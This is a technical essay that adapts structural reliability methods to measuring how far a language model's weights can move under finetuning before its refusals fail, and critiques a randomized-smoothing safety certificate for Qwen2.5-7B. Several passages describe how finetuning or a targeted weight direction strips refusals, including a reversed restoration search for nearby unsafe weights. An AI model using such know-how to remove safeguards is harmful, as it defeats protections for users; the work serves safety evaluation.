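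The plane is a sensible approximation because probability density in standard normal space depends only on distance from the origin, falling off as exp(−‖u‖²/2). The design point therefore has the highest probability density of any point in the failure region, and Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021) call it the most likely failure point in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*. If β is large and there are few dimensions, most of the failure probability usually lies near the design point.

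A real boundary can curve away from the plane. Second-order reliability methods (SORM) take this into account, and the best-known formula is one that Karl Breitung published in 1984:

p_f ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ (1 − βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

In n dimensions the product has n − 1 factors, one for each principal curvature κᵢ of the boundary at the design point. A positive κᵢ means that the boundary bends toward the origin, which puts more of the failure set near the origin and raises the failure probability. A negative κᵢ lowers it. If βκᵢ equals 1, the boundary curves as tightly as a sphere of radius β around the origin, and the formula breaks down. Some software defines curvature with the opposite sign, so the formula in FFPACK's *Second order reliability method*, for example, has a plus sign. According to the same page, which also lists refinements for moderate values, Breitung's formula is meant for large β.

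Ditlevsen and Madsen give an example in which the correction matters. Two dependent inputs X and Y each have an exponential distribution with mean 1, and failure occurs when 3X + 2Y exceeds 18. They apply the Rosenblatt transformation twice, once starting with X and once with Y. Each time, the transformation turns the straight failure boundary into a curve in standard normal space with two points locally nearest the origin. The shape of the curve depends on which input is transformed first.

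| Approximation of p_f | X first | Y first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat boundary at the nearest point (FORM) | 0.00269 | 0.00404 |
| Flat boundaries at both points | 0.00292 | 0.00418 |
| Curved boundaries at both points (SORM) | 0.00293 | 0.00296 |

Integrating the joint density directly gives a failure probability of 0.00294. The estimate from the first-order reliability method (FORM) changes by half depending on which input comes first, which is an arbitrary choice. Accounting for the curvature of the failure boundary reduces this difference to 1%. For the same problem, the Nataf transformation gives 0.00272 when the boundary is approximated as flat at both points.

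FORM can be much further off. In one problem that Roudak and colleagues collected, a small mass and spring are mounted on a larger mass and spring and shaken from below. They report a FORM index of 2.10, while simulation gives the equivalent of 2.74. The corresponding failure probabilities are 0.018 and 0.003, so FORM overestimates the probability of failure almost sixfold. SORM gives an index of 2.67, which removes most of the error.

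### The generalized index

The distance β is the same for every boundary that has the same nearest point, whether the boundary wraps around the origin or bends sharply away from it. Ove Ditlevsen proposed a measure in 1979 that distinguishes these cases. The generalized reliability index is

Φ⁻¹(1 − p_f),

the failure probability restated as a distance. It is how far away a flat boundary would have to be to produce the same failure probability. If the boundary really is flat, it equals β.

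β and the generalized index can differ greatly. Ditlevsen and Madsen consider a structure that must survive a series of independent random loads. With one load, both indices are 5. With 10,000 loads, β is still 5 because the nearest failure still involves a single extreme load, but any of the 10,000 loads could be the extreme one. The generalized index therefore falls to about 2.9, and the failure probability rises from roughly 3 in 10 million to 2 in 1,000.

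The generalized index can only be computed once p_f is known, so it loses the practical appeal of β, which was that engineers could use it without calculating p_f.

### What FORM assumes

FORM's probability estimate is trustworthy only under four conditions.

- The engineer knows the probability distributions of the inputs, including their tails. Ditlevsen and Madsen imagine two engineers who each design a cable for β = 4.75 from the same load data. One fits a normal distribution and the other a lognormal, and the data can't show which is right. If the load's standard deviation is 30% of its mean, the first engineer's cable needs only 63% of the strength of the second's.
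- The limit state function is differentiable, at least near the design point, because HL-RF steers by the gradient. If g only records pass or fail, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and engineers turn to sampling methods.
- One design point dominates. A steel truss with 13 bars fails if any bar does. If the bars' strengths are independent and each bar has a β of 4.57, the generalized index of the truss is only 4.0, because its failure probability is 13 times that of a single bar. Engineers can handle a moderate number of such points by fitting a plane at each.
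- The boundary is nearly flat around the design point. By Ditlevsen and Madsen's rule of thumb, β stays within about 5% of the generalized index if the principal curvatures add up to no more than a tenth of β. Slight bends can exceed that limit in a space of many dimensions, since every dimension but one contributes a curvature to the sum.

FORM produces no warning when one of these conditions fails. Ansys' documentation page *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)* notes that the method provides no measure of its own accuracy, such as a confidence level. Ditlevsen and Madsen recommend checking the result by simulation, despite the computing time.

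### Target values in design codes

Most engineers never compute β for an ordinary building. They follow a design code, which requires them to reduce the assumed strength by one factor and increase the assumed load by another. The committee that writes the code can choose those factors so that structures built to it have a β close to a target value.

Eurocode EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, sets such targets. For ordinary buildings, its 2002 edition recommends a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years, or 4.7 over one year. The two targets are nearly equivalent. A β of 4.7 corresponds to a failure probability of 1.3 in a million per year, or 6.5 in 100,000 over 50 independent years, and a β of 3.8 corresponds to 7.2 in 100,000.

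The part with a mean resistance of 10 has a β of 2.4, so it would fall well short of the 50-year target if S were the largest load in 50 years. Raising its mean resistance to 13.5 without changing its standard deviation gives a β of (13.5 − 4)/2.5 = 3.8. At the new design point, the resistance and the load both equal 10.08, which is 0.747 times the mean resistance and 2.52 times the mean load. A committee could therefore write the rule as "0.747 times the mean resistance must be at least 2.52 times the mean load", and a designer could apply it without knowing probability theory. Real codes usually start from cautious estimates of strength and load instead of means, so their factors are closer to 1.

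Engineers treat the probabilities behind these targets as notional, meaning they don't expect 7.2 in 100,000 buildings to collapse within 50 years. One reason is that the calculation leaves out human errors in design, construction and use. According to *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter, these errors cause most structural failures, so calculated failure probabilities are much smaller than the observed rates.

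Small modeling errors also have large effects on small probabilities. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, studied the collapse of a 3-meter-high soil slope. They found that a 3% scatter in the computed safety factor could double a failure probability of 0.001. When they switched to another common method of slope analysis, the failure probabilities in two cases were 2.6 and 8.3 times lower, although both methods predicted a slip in much the same place.

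Ditlevsen and Madsen conclude that two values of β are comparable only if they come from the same kind of model, with distribution types that the code prescribes. They advise against comparing the resulting probabilities with the observed risks of traffic accidents or smoking.

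## How could a reliability index be built for a model's weights?

No one appears to have published a reliability index for a language model's weights. The steps engineers use to build an index for structures also apply to weights, so one can define such an index in theory, but nobody has tested it. Several of the steps also require choices that engineers don't face with bridges.

Researchers have applied reliability engineering to language models in other ways. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failing, given the mix of tasks expected in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats every response as an independent trial and estimates the probability that a single response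 fails. Both keep the weights fixed. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) instead uses language models to analyze the reliability of structures.

Work on unreliable chips comes closer to a reliability index. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) studied hardware whose artificial neurons fail at random. They call a network fault tolerant if the probability that these failures raise its loss (its error score) by ε or more is at most δ. This is a failure probability over random weight changes, and its limit state function is ε minus the rise in loss. They proved that approximating the average error is NP-hard in general, so they estimated the error's mean and variance with a Taylor expansion around the intact network, which is much the same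 approximation that Cornell's index uses.

*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the worst combination of small, bounded errors in a chip's stored weights. The search found combinations that drove the error rate close to 100%. Averages over 100,000 random draws looked stable and were far below these worst-case error rates. But finetuning changes weights through training, so its updates are neither independent nor bounded the way chip errors are.

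### The uncertain quantity

A reliability index for a released model would replace a bridge's uncertain loads and strengths with Δθ, the update to the weights from a finetuning job. Δθ is uncertain because nobody knows which dataset, method and settings the next user will choose.

The first decision is therefore which population of jobs to consider, for example one epoch of full finetuning on the kinds of data that a company's customers have. One would then run N jobs from this population, all starting from the released weights θ₀, and estimate

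m = (1/N) Σ Δθᵢ and C = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (Δθᵢ − m)(Δθᵢ − m)ᵀ.

Here m is the average update, and C is the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of the updates in any direction.

The index is measured from the expected state, θ₀ + m, where an average job ends, rather than from θ₀. If the average job already breaks refusal, the index is negative, even though the released model refuses reliably. One could instead measure from θ₀ by setting m to zero and replacing C with the average of ΔθᵢΔθᵢᵀ, which counts any shared drift as part of the spread. The two versions measure slightly different things, so anyone publishing an index would have to specify which one they used.

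FORM also needs a full probability distribution. The simplest assumption is that updates are normal with mean m and covariance C. A population that mixes short and long jobs would violate this, because long jobs move the weights much farther and produce more extreme updates than a normal distribution would. LoRA causes a different problem, because the sum of two rank-16 updates usually has rank 32, so the average of several LoRA jobs is a point that no single rank-16 job could reach.

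If the assumptions hold and the failure boundary is nearly flat, Φ(β) estimates the share of jobs that leave the model safe, which is the third unit of finetuning tolerance. Deliberate attacks don't fit this framework because an attacker chooses the update, and no sample of past jobs gives a probability for that choice.

### A limit state for refusal

The most direct limit state function is the failure threshold minus the attack success rate,

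g(Δθ) = τ − ASR(θ₀ + Δθ).

The attack success rate (ASR) matches the definition of failure exactly, but it is hard to use in a search. If an evaluator uses 100 prompts and the model always picks its most probable next token, the ASR can change only in jumps of one percentage point. The usual search for the design point requires a nonzero slope, but the ASR's slope is zero between jumps.

Springer and colleagues use a smooth measure that could stand in for the ASR. They define a model's alignment as u(θ), the average log-probability that it gives to a set of reference responses. If the references are refusals, a suitable limit state function is

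g(Δθ) = c − [u(θ₀) − u(θ₀ + Δθ)],

where c is the largest acceptable drop. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to every weight.

The value of c has to come from experiments. One could finetune several copies of the model, compare each copy's ASR with its drop in log-probability, and set c at the drop where the ASR usually crosses τ. If copies with equal drops have very different ASRs, no value of c will work well.

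An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on average safety degradation and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. For example, if the log-probability of the safe response falls by 10 on five prompts out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average drop is 0.5, the same as if it had fallen by 0.5 on every prompt. But a drop of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times less probable, so the model has probably lost five refusals, while a drop of 0.5 on every prompt may not have caused it to lose any.

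A third option is to let the model sample its responses at random instead of always picking the most likely token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe rate as an expected value over such samples, which is the total probability of all the responses a judge would call unsafe. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so the unsafe rate does too, even though each verdict is yes or no. However, estimating the slope of the unsafe rate takes many graded samples.

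Their method for restoring safety could be adapted to run the search without backward passes. Each iteration makes 30 noisy copies of the model, scores their responses, and moves the weights toward the noise that scored well, while also pulling them back toward their starting point. With the scoring reversed, the same procedure would search for unsafe weights close to the original model.

### Standardized distance in two dimensions

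Once the updates have a mean and a covariance, the standardized coordinates are u = C^(−1/2)(Δθ − m), and the reliability index is

β = min √((Δθ − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Δθ − m)) over all Δθ with g(Δθ) = 0.

The formula measures movement in each direction in units of the updates' standard deviation in that direction. If m is zero and every direction has the same variance, β is the Euclidean distance to failure divided by the shared standard deviation. Otherwise, the nearest failure as measured by β may differ from the nearest by Euclidean distance.

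Suppose only two directions matter: a task direction, along which the model improves at its new task, and a safety direction, along which its refusals weaken. The updates average zero and vary independently along the two directions. The model fails once it moves 2 units along the task direction or 0.3 units along the safety direction.

| | Task direction | Safety direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance to failure | 2 | 0.3 |
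| Standard deviation of updates | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Standardized distance | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of crossing | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The nearest failure is along the safety direction in Euclidean distance but along the task direction in standardized distance, so β is 4. An ordinary job is about 32,000 times as likely to fail by moving too far along the task direction as along the safety direction, even though the task boundary is almost seven times as far away in Euclidean distance.

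The Euclidean distance is the relevant one for an attacker, who can aim along the safety direction and needs to move only 0.3 units. A defense that pushed the safety boundary out to 0.6 would double that distance, but it would leave β at 4 and do almost nothing for ordinary users.

The result also depends on estimates that could easily be wrong. If the average job moved 1 unit along the task direction instead of zero, β would fall to 2 and about 2.3% of jobs would fail. If the standard deviation along the safety direction were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the standardized distance to the safety boundary would be 3.75, and that boundary would become the nearest one.

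### Choosing a ruler

The example assumes that weight space has units, but weights have no natural units. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows the problem this causes in networks that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves every output unchanged.

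The smallest case has one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second. For an input of 1 and positive weights, the output is ab. Suppose the network counts as safe when its output is above 0.5. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, which outputs 1 for this input.

From (1, 1), the nearest failure is at (0.707, 0.707), a Euclidean distance of 0.414. From (10, 0.1), lowering b by 0.05 is enough to cause failure. Rescaling therefore shortens the Euclidean margin by a factor of about eight without changing the network's behavior.

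| Ruler | Margin at (1, 1) | Margin at (10, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | 0.414 | 0.050 |
| Distance relative to layer norms | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Fisher distance, added up along a path | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance of updates, with updates rescaled too | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Covariance of updates, with updates unchanged | 4.14 | 0.50 |

The last two rows assume that updates from (1, 1) average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each weight.

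Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same problem. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such symmetries. In standard attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, a change to the key weights can undo the effect of transforming the query weights by any invertible matrix. Models such as Llama encode word positions in a way that rules out some of these transformations, but simple rescaling can still be undone.

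VISAGE already measures **distance relative to layer norms**. The rescaling doesn't affect this measure, because halving b is a 50% change whether b started at 1 or at 0.1. The measure also has some theoretical support. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for simple layered networks, the relative changes in the layers limit how much the output can change.

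Measuring a move relative to the layer's norm doesn't correct for every kind of rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual neurons can change measures that are unaffected by rescaling whole layers. For example, if two neurons each have an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, switching off the first by setting its outgoing weight to zero is a move of 71% of the outgoing layer's norm. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but switching off that neuron then takes a move of only 10%.

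Evidence from image classifiers also counts against plain Euclidean distance. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) compares two ways of limiting how far each layer can move during finetuning. One uses Euclidean distance, and the other uses the largest total change among the weights feeding any one neuron. Euclidean distance usually performed worse. The goal was to improve accuracy on the new task, so the result provides little evidence about which distance measure suits refusal.

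The Fisher information matrix F measures the length of a small move in weight space by how much the move changes the model's output probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that a sharpness measure built on F stays the same under weight changes that preserve the network's function, while the same changes can make its Euclidean counterpart arbitrarily large or small.

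However, F gives zero length to any small move that leaves the outputs unchanged. Suppose the output ab is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher length of a move from (1, 1) is then |Δa + Δb|. Raising a to 1.707 and lowering b to 0.293 has a length of zero, yet the output falls to 0.5 and the network fails. The length is wrong because F is accurate only near the point where it is computed. Recomputing F along the way and adding up the lengths gives the correct length, 0.5, but this would take an enormous amount of compute for a language model.

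*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) notes that the usual remedy for a singular Fisher matrix is damping, which adds a small constant to its diagonal. Damping gives every move a positive length by mixing in some Euclidean distance, which makes the length depend on scale again.

The margin is also circular if F comes from the model's refusals. Springer and colleagues show that, for small moves from a model whose refusals are already optimal, the log-probability drops by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The boundary where the drop equals c is then at a Fisher distance of √(2c) in every direction. Every model with the same c would get the same margin, so the measure couldn't rank them. F is more useful for locating the boundary than for measuring the distance to it.

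**Distance scaled by the covariance of real updates** comes closest to answering the question, since it compares the distance to failure with how far finetuning usually moves the weights. Whether rescaling changes this measure depends on the kind of rescaling. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a change of coordinates, which only relabels the same points, from a symmetry, which moves the model to a different point with the same behavior. A change of coordinates leaves the standardized distance the same if it is applied to both the weights and the recorded updates.

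But Dinh and colleagues' rescaling moves the model to a new starting point, and training goes differently from there. The first layer's gradient becomes ten times smaller and the second layer's ten times larger. Suppose finetuning lowers the output ab by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. A network starting at (1, 1) fails after 35 steps. One starting at (10, 0.1) fails after the first step, which takes b to zero. Common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel the size of the gradient, but the difference remains. If every step lowers both weights by 0.01, the network starting at (1, 1) fails after 30 steps and the other after 5.

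Two models with identical behavior can tolerate very different amounts of finetuning. A distance measure that always gives them equal margins describes their behavior better but predicts their finetuning tolerance worse. The covariance-based measure can capture the difference if the finetuning jobs are rerun on the rescaled model.

It also gives little weight to symmetry directions, along which small moves don't change the model's output. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along these directions. For one symmetry in a small attention model, the component was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for a random pair of matrices. Updates from plain gradient descent should therefore vary little in these directions, although Adam can introduce some movement because it adjusts each weight separately.

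### Forty runs in seven billion dimensions

The covariance ruler has a serious practical problem when there are only 40 updates for a model with 7 billion weights. C has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which nobody needs to store because the updates contain the same information, but that information covers very few dimensions. Once their mean is subtracted, the updates span at most 39 directions, and C gives every direction perpendicular to those a variance of zero. C is therefore singular, and C⁻¹ doesn't exist. Taken literally, the ruler would put a failure even slightly outside the span of those directions infinitely far away.

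Keeping all 39 directions doesn't work either. When there are more dimensions than jobs, standardizing with the sample covariance puts every job at the same distance from the mean, (N − 1)/√N, unless some of the updates are redundant. For 40 jobs this distance is 6.17. If one of the 40 jobs failed and its end point was the nearest failure, FORM would give a failure probability of less than one in a billion, even though one job in 40 had failed.

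The index therefore has to use only a few directions, far fewer than the number of jobs. Sharma and colleagues likewise describe FORM as suited to problems with few variables. In a precedent from engineering, Robjanghvad and Youwai used a reduced set of coordinates to describe a slope whose soil strength varies from place to place, and searched for the design point in those coordinates. Three approximations of the slope's safety factor gave indices of 1.23, 1.24 and 1.13, and all three failure probabilities agreed with Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers can calculate how much variation the reduced coordinates leave out because they specify the soil model's covariance in advance, but the covariance of finetuning updates is unknown.

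Restricting the index to a subspace assumes that future jobs will stay close to it, or that movement outside it does no harm. A search confined to the subspace can also miss a nearer failure outside it, which would make the model look safer than it is.

The standard way to choose a subspace is to keep the directions with the most variance. In the two-dimensional example, the task direction accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 99% would discard the safety direction. Discarding it would be harmless in that example because the nearest failure, in standardized units, is along the task direction. But if the safety boundary were at 0.15 instead of 0.3, the true index would be 3 and the reduced calculation would still give 4.

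A better approach would be to add directions to which refusal is especially sensitive, computed from the released weights alone. The spread along each added direction is then the standard deviation of the 40 updates' projections onto it. If the updates are roughly normal, this estimate has a standard error of about 11% of its value. Forty runs are therefore enough to measure the spread along a few directions, as long as the directions are chosen without using those runs.

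An alternative is to keep every dimension and add a small variance s² to each, which makes C invertible. In directions that the sample missed, the standardized distance is then the Euclidean distance divided by s, so the result would depend on the value of s the user chose. A failure at a distance of 0.3 in such a direction is 6 standard deviations away if s is 0.05 and 3 if s is 0.1.

### A version that one could compute

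With a small subspace, the Fisher matrix and the covariance combine into a fairly cheap estimate. Suppose that updates average zero, and write an update as Δθ = Lu. The k columns of L are the chosen directions, scaled so that the coordinates u are independent with variance 1. Using ½ΔθᵀFΔθ for the drop in log-probability, the nearest failure is at

β ≈ √(2c/λ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the k × k matrix LᵀFL. This eigenvalue is large when updates often move in directions that damage refusal.

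The formula reproduces the earlier example. If the drop reaches c at 2 units along the task direction and at 0.3 units along the safety direction, F has entries of 0.5c and 22.2c. Multiplying them by the variances, 0.25 and 0.0025, gives 0.125c and 0.056c. The larger one is λ, so β is √(2/0.125) = 4.

The calculation needs only the gradients of some safe responses, projected onto the k directions, rather than the full matrix F. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe responses when they estimated F from random projections of the weights. The finetuning jobs would take most of the compute.

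The estimate is only as good as the quadratic approximation, which holds near the starting weights, and the boundary may lie well beyond that region. A safer approach is to start a full search from the estimate, then load the weights at the resulting design point and measure their ASR. If the ASR there is far from τ, the boundary computed from the smooth stand-in is in the wrong place.

### Margins with a guarantee

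Other theoretical work derives, without sampling, a distance within which no weight change in any direction can cause a failure. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derived such limits for classifiers in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. If every weight in a layer changes by up to ε, the gap between the network's scores for two classes changes by at most ε times the total size of the signals entering that layer, times the maximum factor by which the later layers can amplify the error.

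For the last layer, the limit is 2ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Suppose a model scores the first token of a refusal 5 points above the next-highest token, and the last layer has 4,096 inputs with an average absolute value of 1. The refusal token is then certain to keep a higher score than that token if every weight in the last layer changes by less than 5/8,192, or about 0.0006.

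Such guarantees shrink quickly as networks get deeper. With the constants in Bernstein and colleagues' theorem at their most favorable values, the output of a two-layer network can't change by more than 50% if each layer changes by less than 22% of its norm. In the two-weight network, the real limit for equal changes is 29%, so this guarantee is fairly tight. With 32 layers, the guarantee covers changes of only 1.3% per layer.

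A guaranteed margin is a lower bound on the distance to failure, and it holds against an attacker because it applies in every direction. If the stand-in is accurate, the search for a design point gives an upper bound, because it finds a real failure but may miss a nearer one. Computing both would bracket the true distance, though for a deep network the bounds could be too far apart to be useful.

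## How far can the averaged score and the distance to failure disagree?

Two models can have the same VISAGE score and very different safety margins. If the average includes every sampled copy, a model that is perfectly safe out to α = 0.3 but whose ASR then rises steeply can score 60, the same as a model with an ASR of 40% everywhere.

With a failure threshold of 10%, the leaky model has failed before any finetuning, while the steep model can move 0.3 in a random direction before it fails. Raising the threshold to 50% reverses the order but leaves the score at 60. The leaky model then stays in the safe set over the whole range that VISAGE covers, while the steep model still fails at 0.3.

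One can easily fix this mismatch by marking each perturbed copy as safe or failed and computing the share that are safe, instead of averaging the ASRs. But that share still depends on how much of the surrounding weight space the failure set fills, while the distance to failure depends only on the set's nearest point.

### A flat boundary

The two measures agree exactly if the failure boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian. Let the failure set be a half-space, meaning everything beyond a plane at distance r from the released weights, and add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. As in FORM, only movement perpendicular to the plane counts, so the share of copies that fail is

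p_f = Φ(−r/σ).

One unit of standard normal space is σ here, so the generalized reliability index and β are both r/σ. The relation also gives the distance r from the failure rate. If 10% of copies fail at σ = 0.003, the plane must be 1.28 × 0.003 = 0.0038 units away.

### The smoothing theorem

If the boundary isn't flat, the share of failed copies no longer determines the distance, but a weaker result holds for any boundary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved it for classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of an image. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine and colleagues, 2019) extended it to any function with values between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues then applied it to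 a language model's weights, with the benchmark score as the function.

Let S(θ) be the share of harmful prompts that the model handles safely, and let S̄(θ) be the average of S over noisy copies of θ. Finetuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + δ. Suppose we know only that S̄(θ₀) = p. The following four-step argument shows how low S̄(θ₀ + δ) could be.

1. The noisy copies were scattered around θ₀ and are now scattered around θ₀ + δ. The move multiplies the probability density at a point θ by exp[(δ·(θ − θ₀) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²], which increases the farther θ lies in the direction of δ.
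2. An adversary who could place failures anywhere, but had to keep the original average at p, would put them where this factor is largest. That means filling the half-space beyond a plane perpendicular to δ.
3. The original average is p only if the plane is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from θ₀, by the half-space formula.
4. Finetuning brings the model ‖δ‖ closer to the plane, so the average falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). No other arrangement of failures gives a lower value.

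Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ₀ + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ₀)) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Φ⁻¹(S̄) is a generalized reliability index for the noise-averaged model, where survival means that a random noisy copy handles a random harmful prompt safely. By the theorem, finetuning can lower this index by at most the distance the weights move divided by σ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this limit is the tightest possible given only p, since the half-space reaches it exactly.

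The guarantee applies to the noise-averaged model, not to the finetuned weights. For example, a model could answer every harmful request inside a ball of radius 1 in weight space and refuse them all everywhere else. If the nearest point of the ball is 0.1 units from the released weights, finetuning could take the model to the center by moving it 1.1 units. At σ = 0.003, noise would move a model with 7 billion weights about 251 units, far outside the ball. The noise-averaged score is therefore practically perfect even at the center, as the theorem requires, but the finetuned model answers every harmful request when run without noise.

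Chen and colleagues include the noise in their theorem, but their abstract describes the result more broadly, as a bound on the degradation from any finetuning. They suggest running the model with one random draw of noise and report that this gives results comparable to an average over several draws. Their formal argument for using a single draw requires a limit on how fast the benchmark score can change with the weights. A score built from yes-or-no verdicts has no such limit because it changes in jumps. A company that hosts finetuned models could add the noise itself, but someone who downloads the weights to remove the model's safeguards has no reason to add it.

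### The guarantee for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their worked case, with σ = 0.003 and an average safety score of at least 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 after a move of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038 units.

Chen and colleagues list the guaranteed region as 0.01 instead. With an average of 0.9, a move of that length lowers the guaranteed score to 0.02. Their figure would make more sense for a model whose noisy copies were all safe, since 100,000 safe copies would support a distance of about 0.012.

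The noise has a length of 251 by their figures, or about 260 counting all 7.6 billion of the model's weights. They also measured how far several kinds of real training moved the weights. The table compares those distances with the guaranteed distance of 0.0038 and the noise length.

| Update | Length | Multiple of guaranteed distance | Share of noise length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 | 18 | 0.03% |
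| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 65 | 0.1% |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 820 | 1.3% |
| Base model to instruction-tuned model | 25.98 | 6,800 | 10% |
| Instruction-tuned model to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version | 152.06 | 40,000 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version distilled by DeepSeek | 358.99 | 93,000 | 143% |

Even the shortest update is 18 times the length the guarantee covers. Most of the updates are shorter than the noise, but Chen and colleagues' own figures show that the DeepSeek model moved 43% farther than the noise, which contradicts their conclusion that finetuning always stays within the basin. For the other models, even an update shorter than the noise may be unsafe, because the noise length describes the basin only in random directions.

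A wider basin would not close the gap between 0.0038 and 251, because both numbers are proportional to σ. Their ratio, about 65,000 here, depends only on the number of weights and the average score. To cover the shorter Alpaca update with the same average score, the model would have to tolerate noise of σ = 0.195, about ten times the size of a typical weight if typical weights are around 0.02.

Chen and colleagues found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as large as that of the 7-billion-weight model, and they argue that very large models could eventually learn new tasks without leaving the guaranteed region. They acknowledge that current models can't yet do this. The guaranteed distance would have to double more than four times to cover even the AdvBench update.

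The theorem is more useful for images, which have far fewer dimensions. For a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194. With this noise, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers within a distance of 1 for 37% of their test images. The noise is still much longer than the guaranteed distance, but a change of length 1 is large enough to matter because it could shift ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255.

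### Where the noise goes

Gaussian noise is most dense at its center, but almost none of it lands there. In a standard normal space with d dimensions, the probability of landing at distance r from the origin is proportional to

r^(d−1) × exp(−r²/2).

The exponential factor shrinks as the distance r grows. The other factor measures how much space there is at each distance, and with many dimensions it grows so fast that the product of the two keeps rising until r is close to √d. According to *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on a method for statistical computing, the distance has a standard deviation of about 0.71 whatever the number of dimensions. The most likely distance is 3.0 in 10 dimensions, 10.0 in 100 and 31.6 in 1,000. In 7 billion dimensions it is about 84,000, so with a standard deviation of only 0.71 the noisy copies lie on a thin shell.

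The noise is spread over all the dimensions, so a noisy copy of Qwen2.5-7B moves 251 units in total but typically only about 0.003 units along any one direction chosen in advance. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* (2015) describes the samples as lying where a thin shell meets a slab around the shell's equator. Nearly all the samples are close to the equator, whichever direction one picks as the pole.

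Finetuning can move the weights entirely along a single direction. The AdvBench update is 0.071 units long, or about 24 standard deviations of the random noise along that direction. The probability that the noise moves the weights at least that far in the same direction is about 1 in 10¹²³.

If a flat failure boundary lay there, the half-space formula would still be correct, with a generalized index of 24. But nobody could measure that index, because no feasible sample would contain a failure. If 100,000 sampled copies were all safe, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that the index is at least 3.9. A model with a boundary at 0.071 units and one with a boundary a thousand times farther away would produce the same test result.

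VISAGE has the same limitation, and its samples are also far apart. A model with 7 billion weights of typical size 0.02 has a norm of about 1,700, so neighboring samples along a VISAGE direction are more than 80 units apart. Four of the six updates in the table are shorter than that.

### The worst-case direction

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction instead of sampling at random. They adjusted a direction by gradient steps to make the model perform as badly as possible, resetting its length after each step to match that of random noise. They then moved the weights gradually along this direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, and tested safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

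In every case, performance was already at its worst at the smallest distance plotted. The curves for the four abilities coincide. Along random directions, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B kept its full safety score up to noise of 0.001 per weight, a distance of about 84 units.

The plot gives only an upper limit on the distance to failure, and perhaps a loose one. If it uses the same spacing as the table for random directions, the smallest distance plotted is 0.0005 per weight, or about 42 units. That is longer than the Alpaca updates and the whole path from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. Lu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that failure can be close, because harmful training removed most refusals within 1 unit of the start.

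A direction that destroys every ability also doesn't quite suit an attacker, who wants an unsafe model that is still useful. If the failure set includes only such models, the nearest failure may be farther away than it appears in the worst-case plot.

Moving the weights in one particular direction can weaken refusal far more than moving them the same distance in a random direction. Suppose that refusal weakens in proportion to movement along some direction that involves all d weights. The small effects of changing each weight add up in a move straight along that direction, but they mostly cancel in a random move of the same length, so its total effect is typically smaller by a factor of √d. For a model with 7 billion weights, the coordinated move is about 84,000 times as effective as a typical random one.

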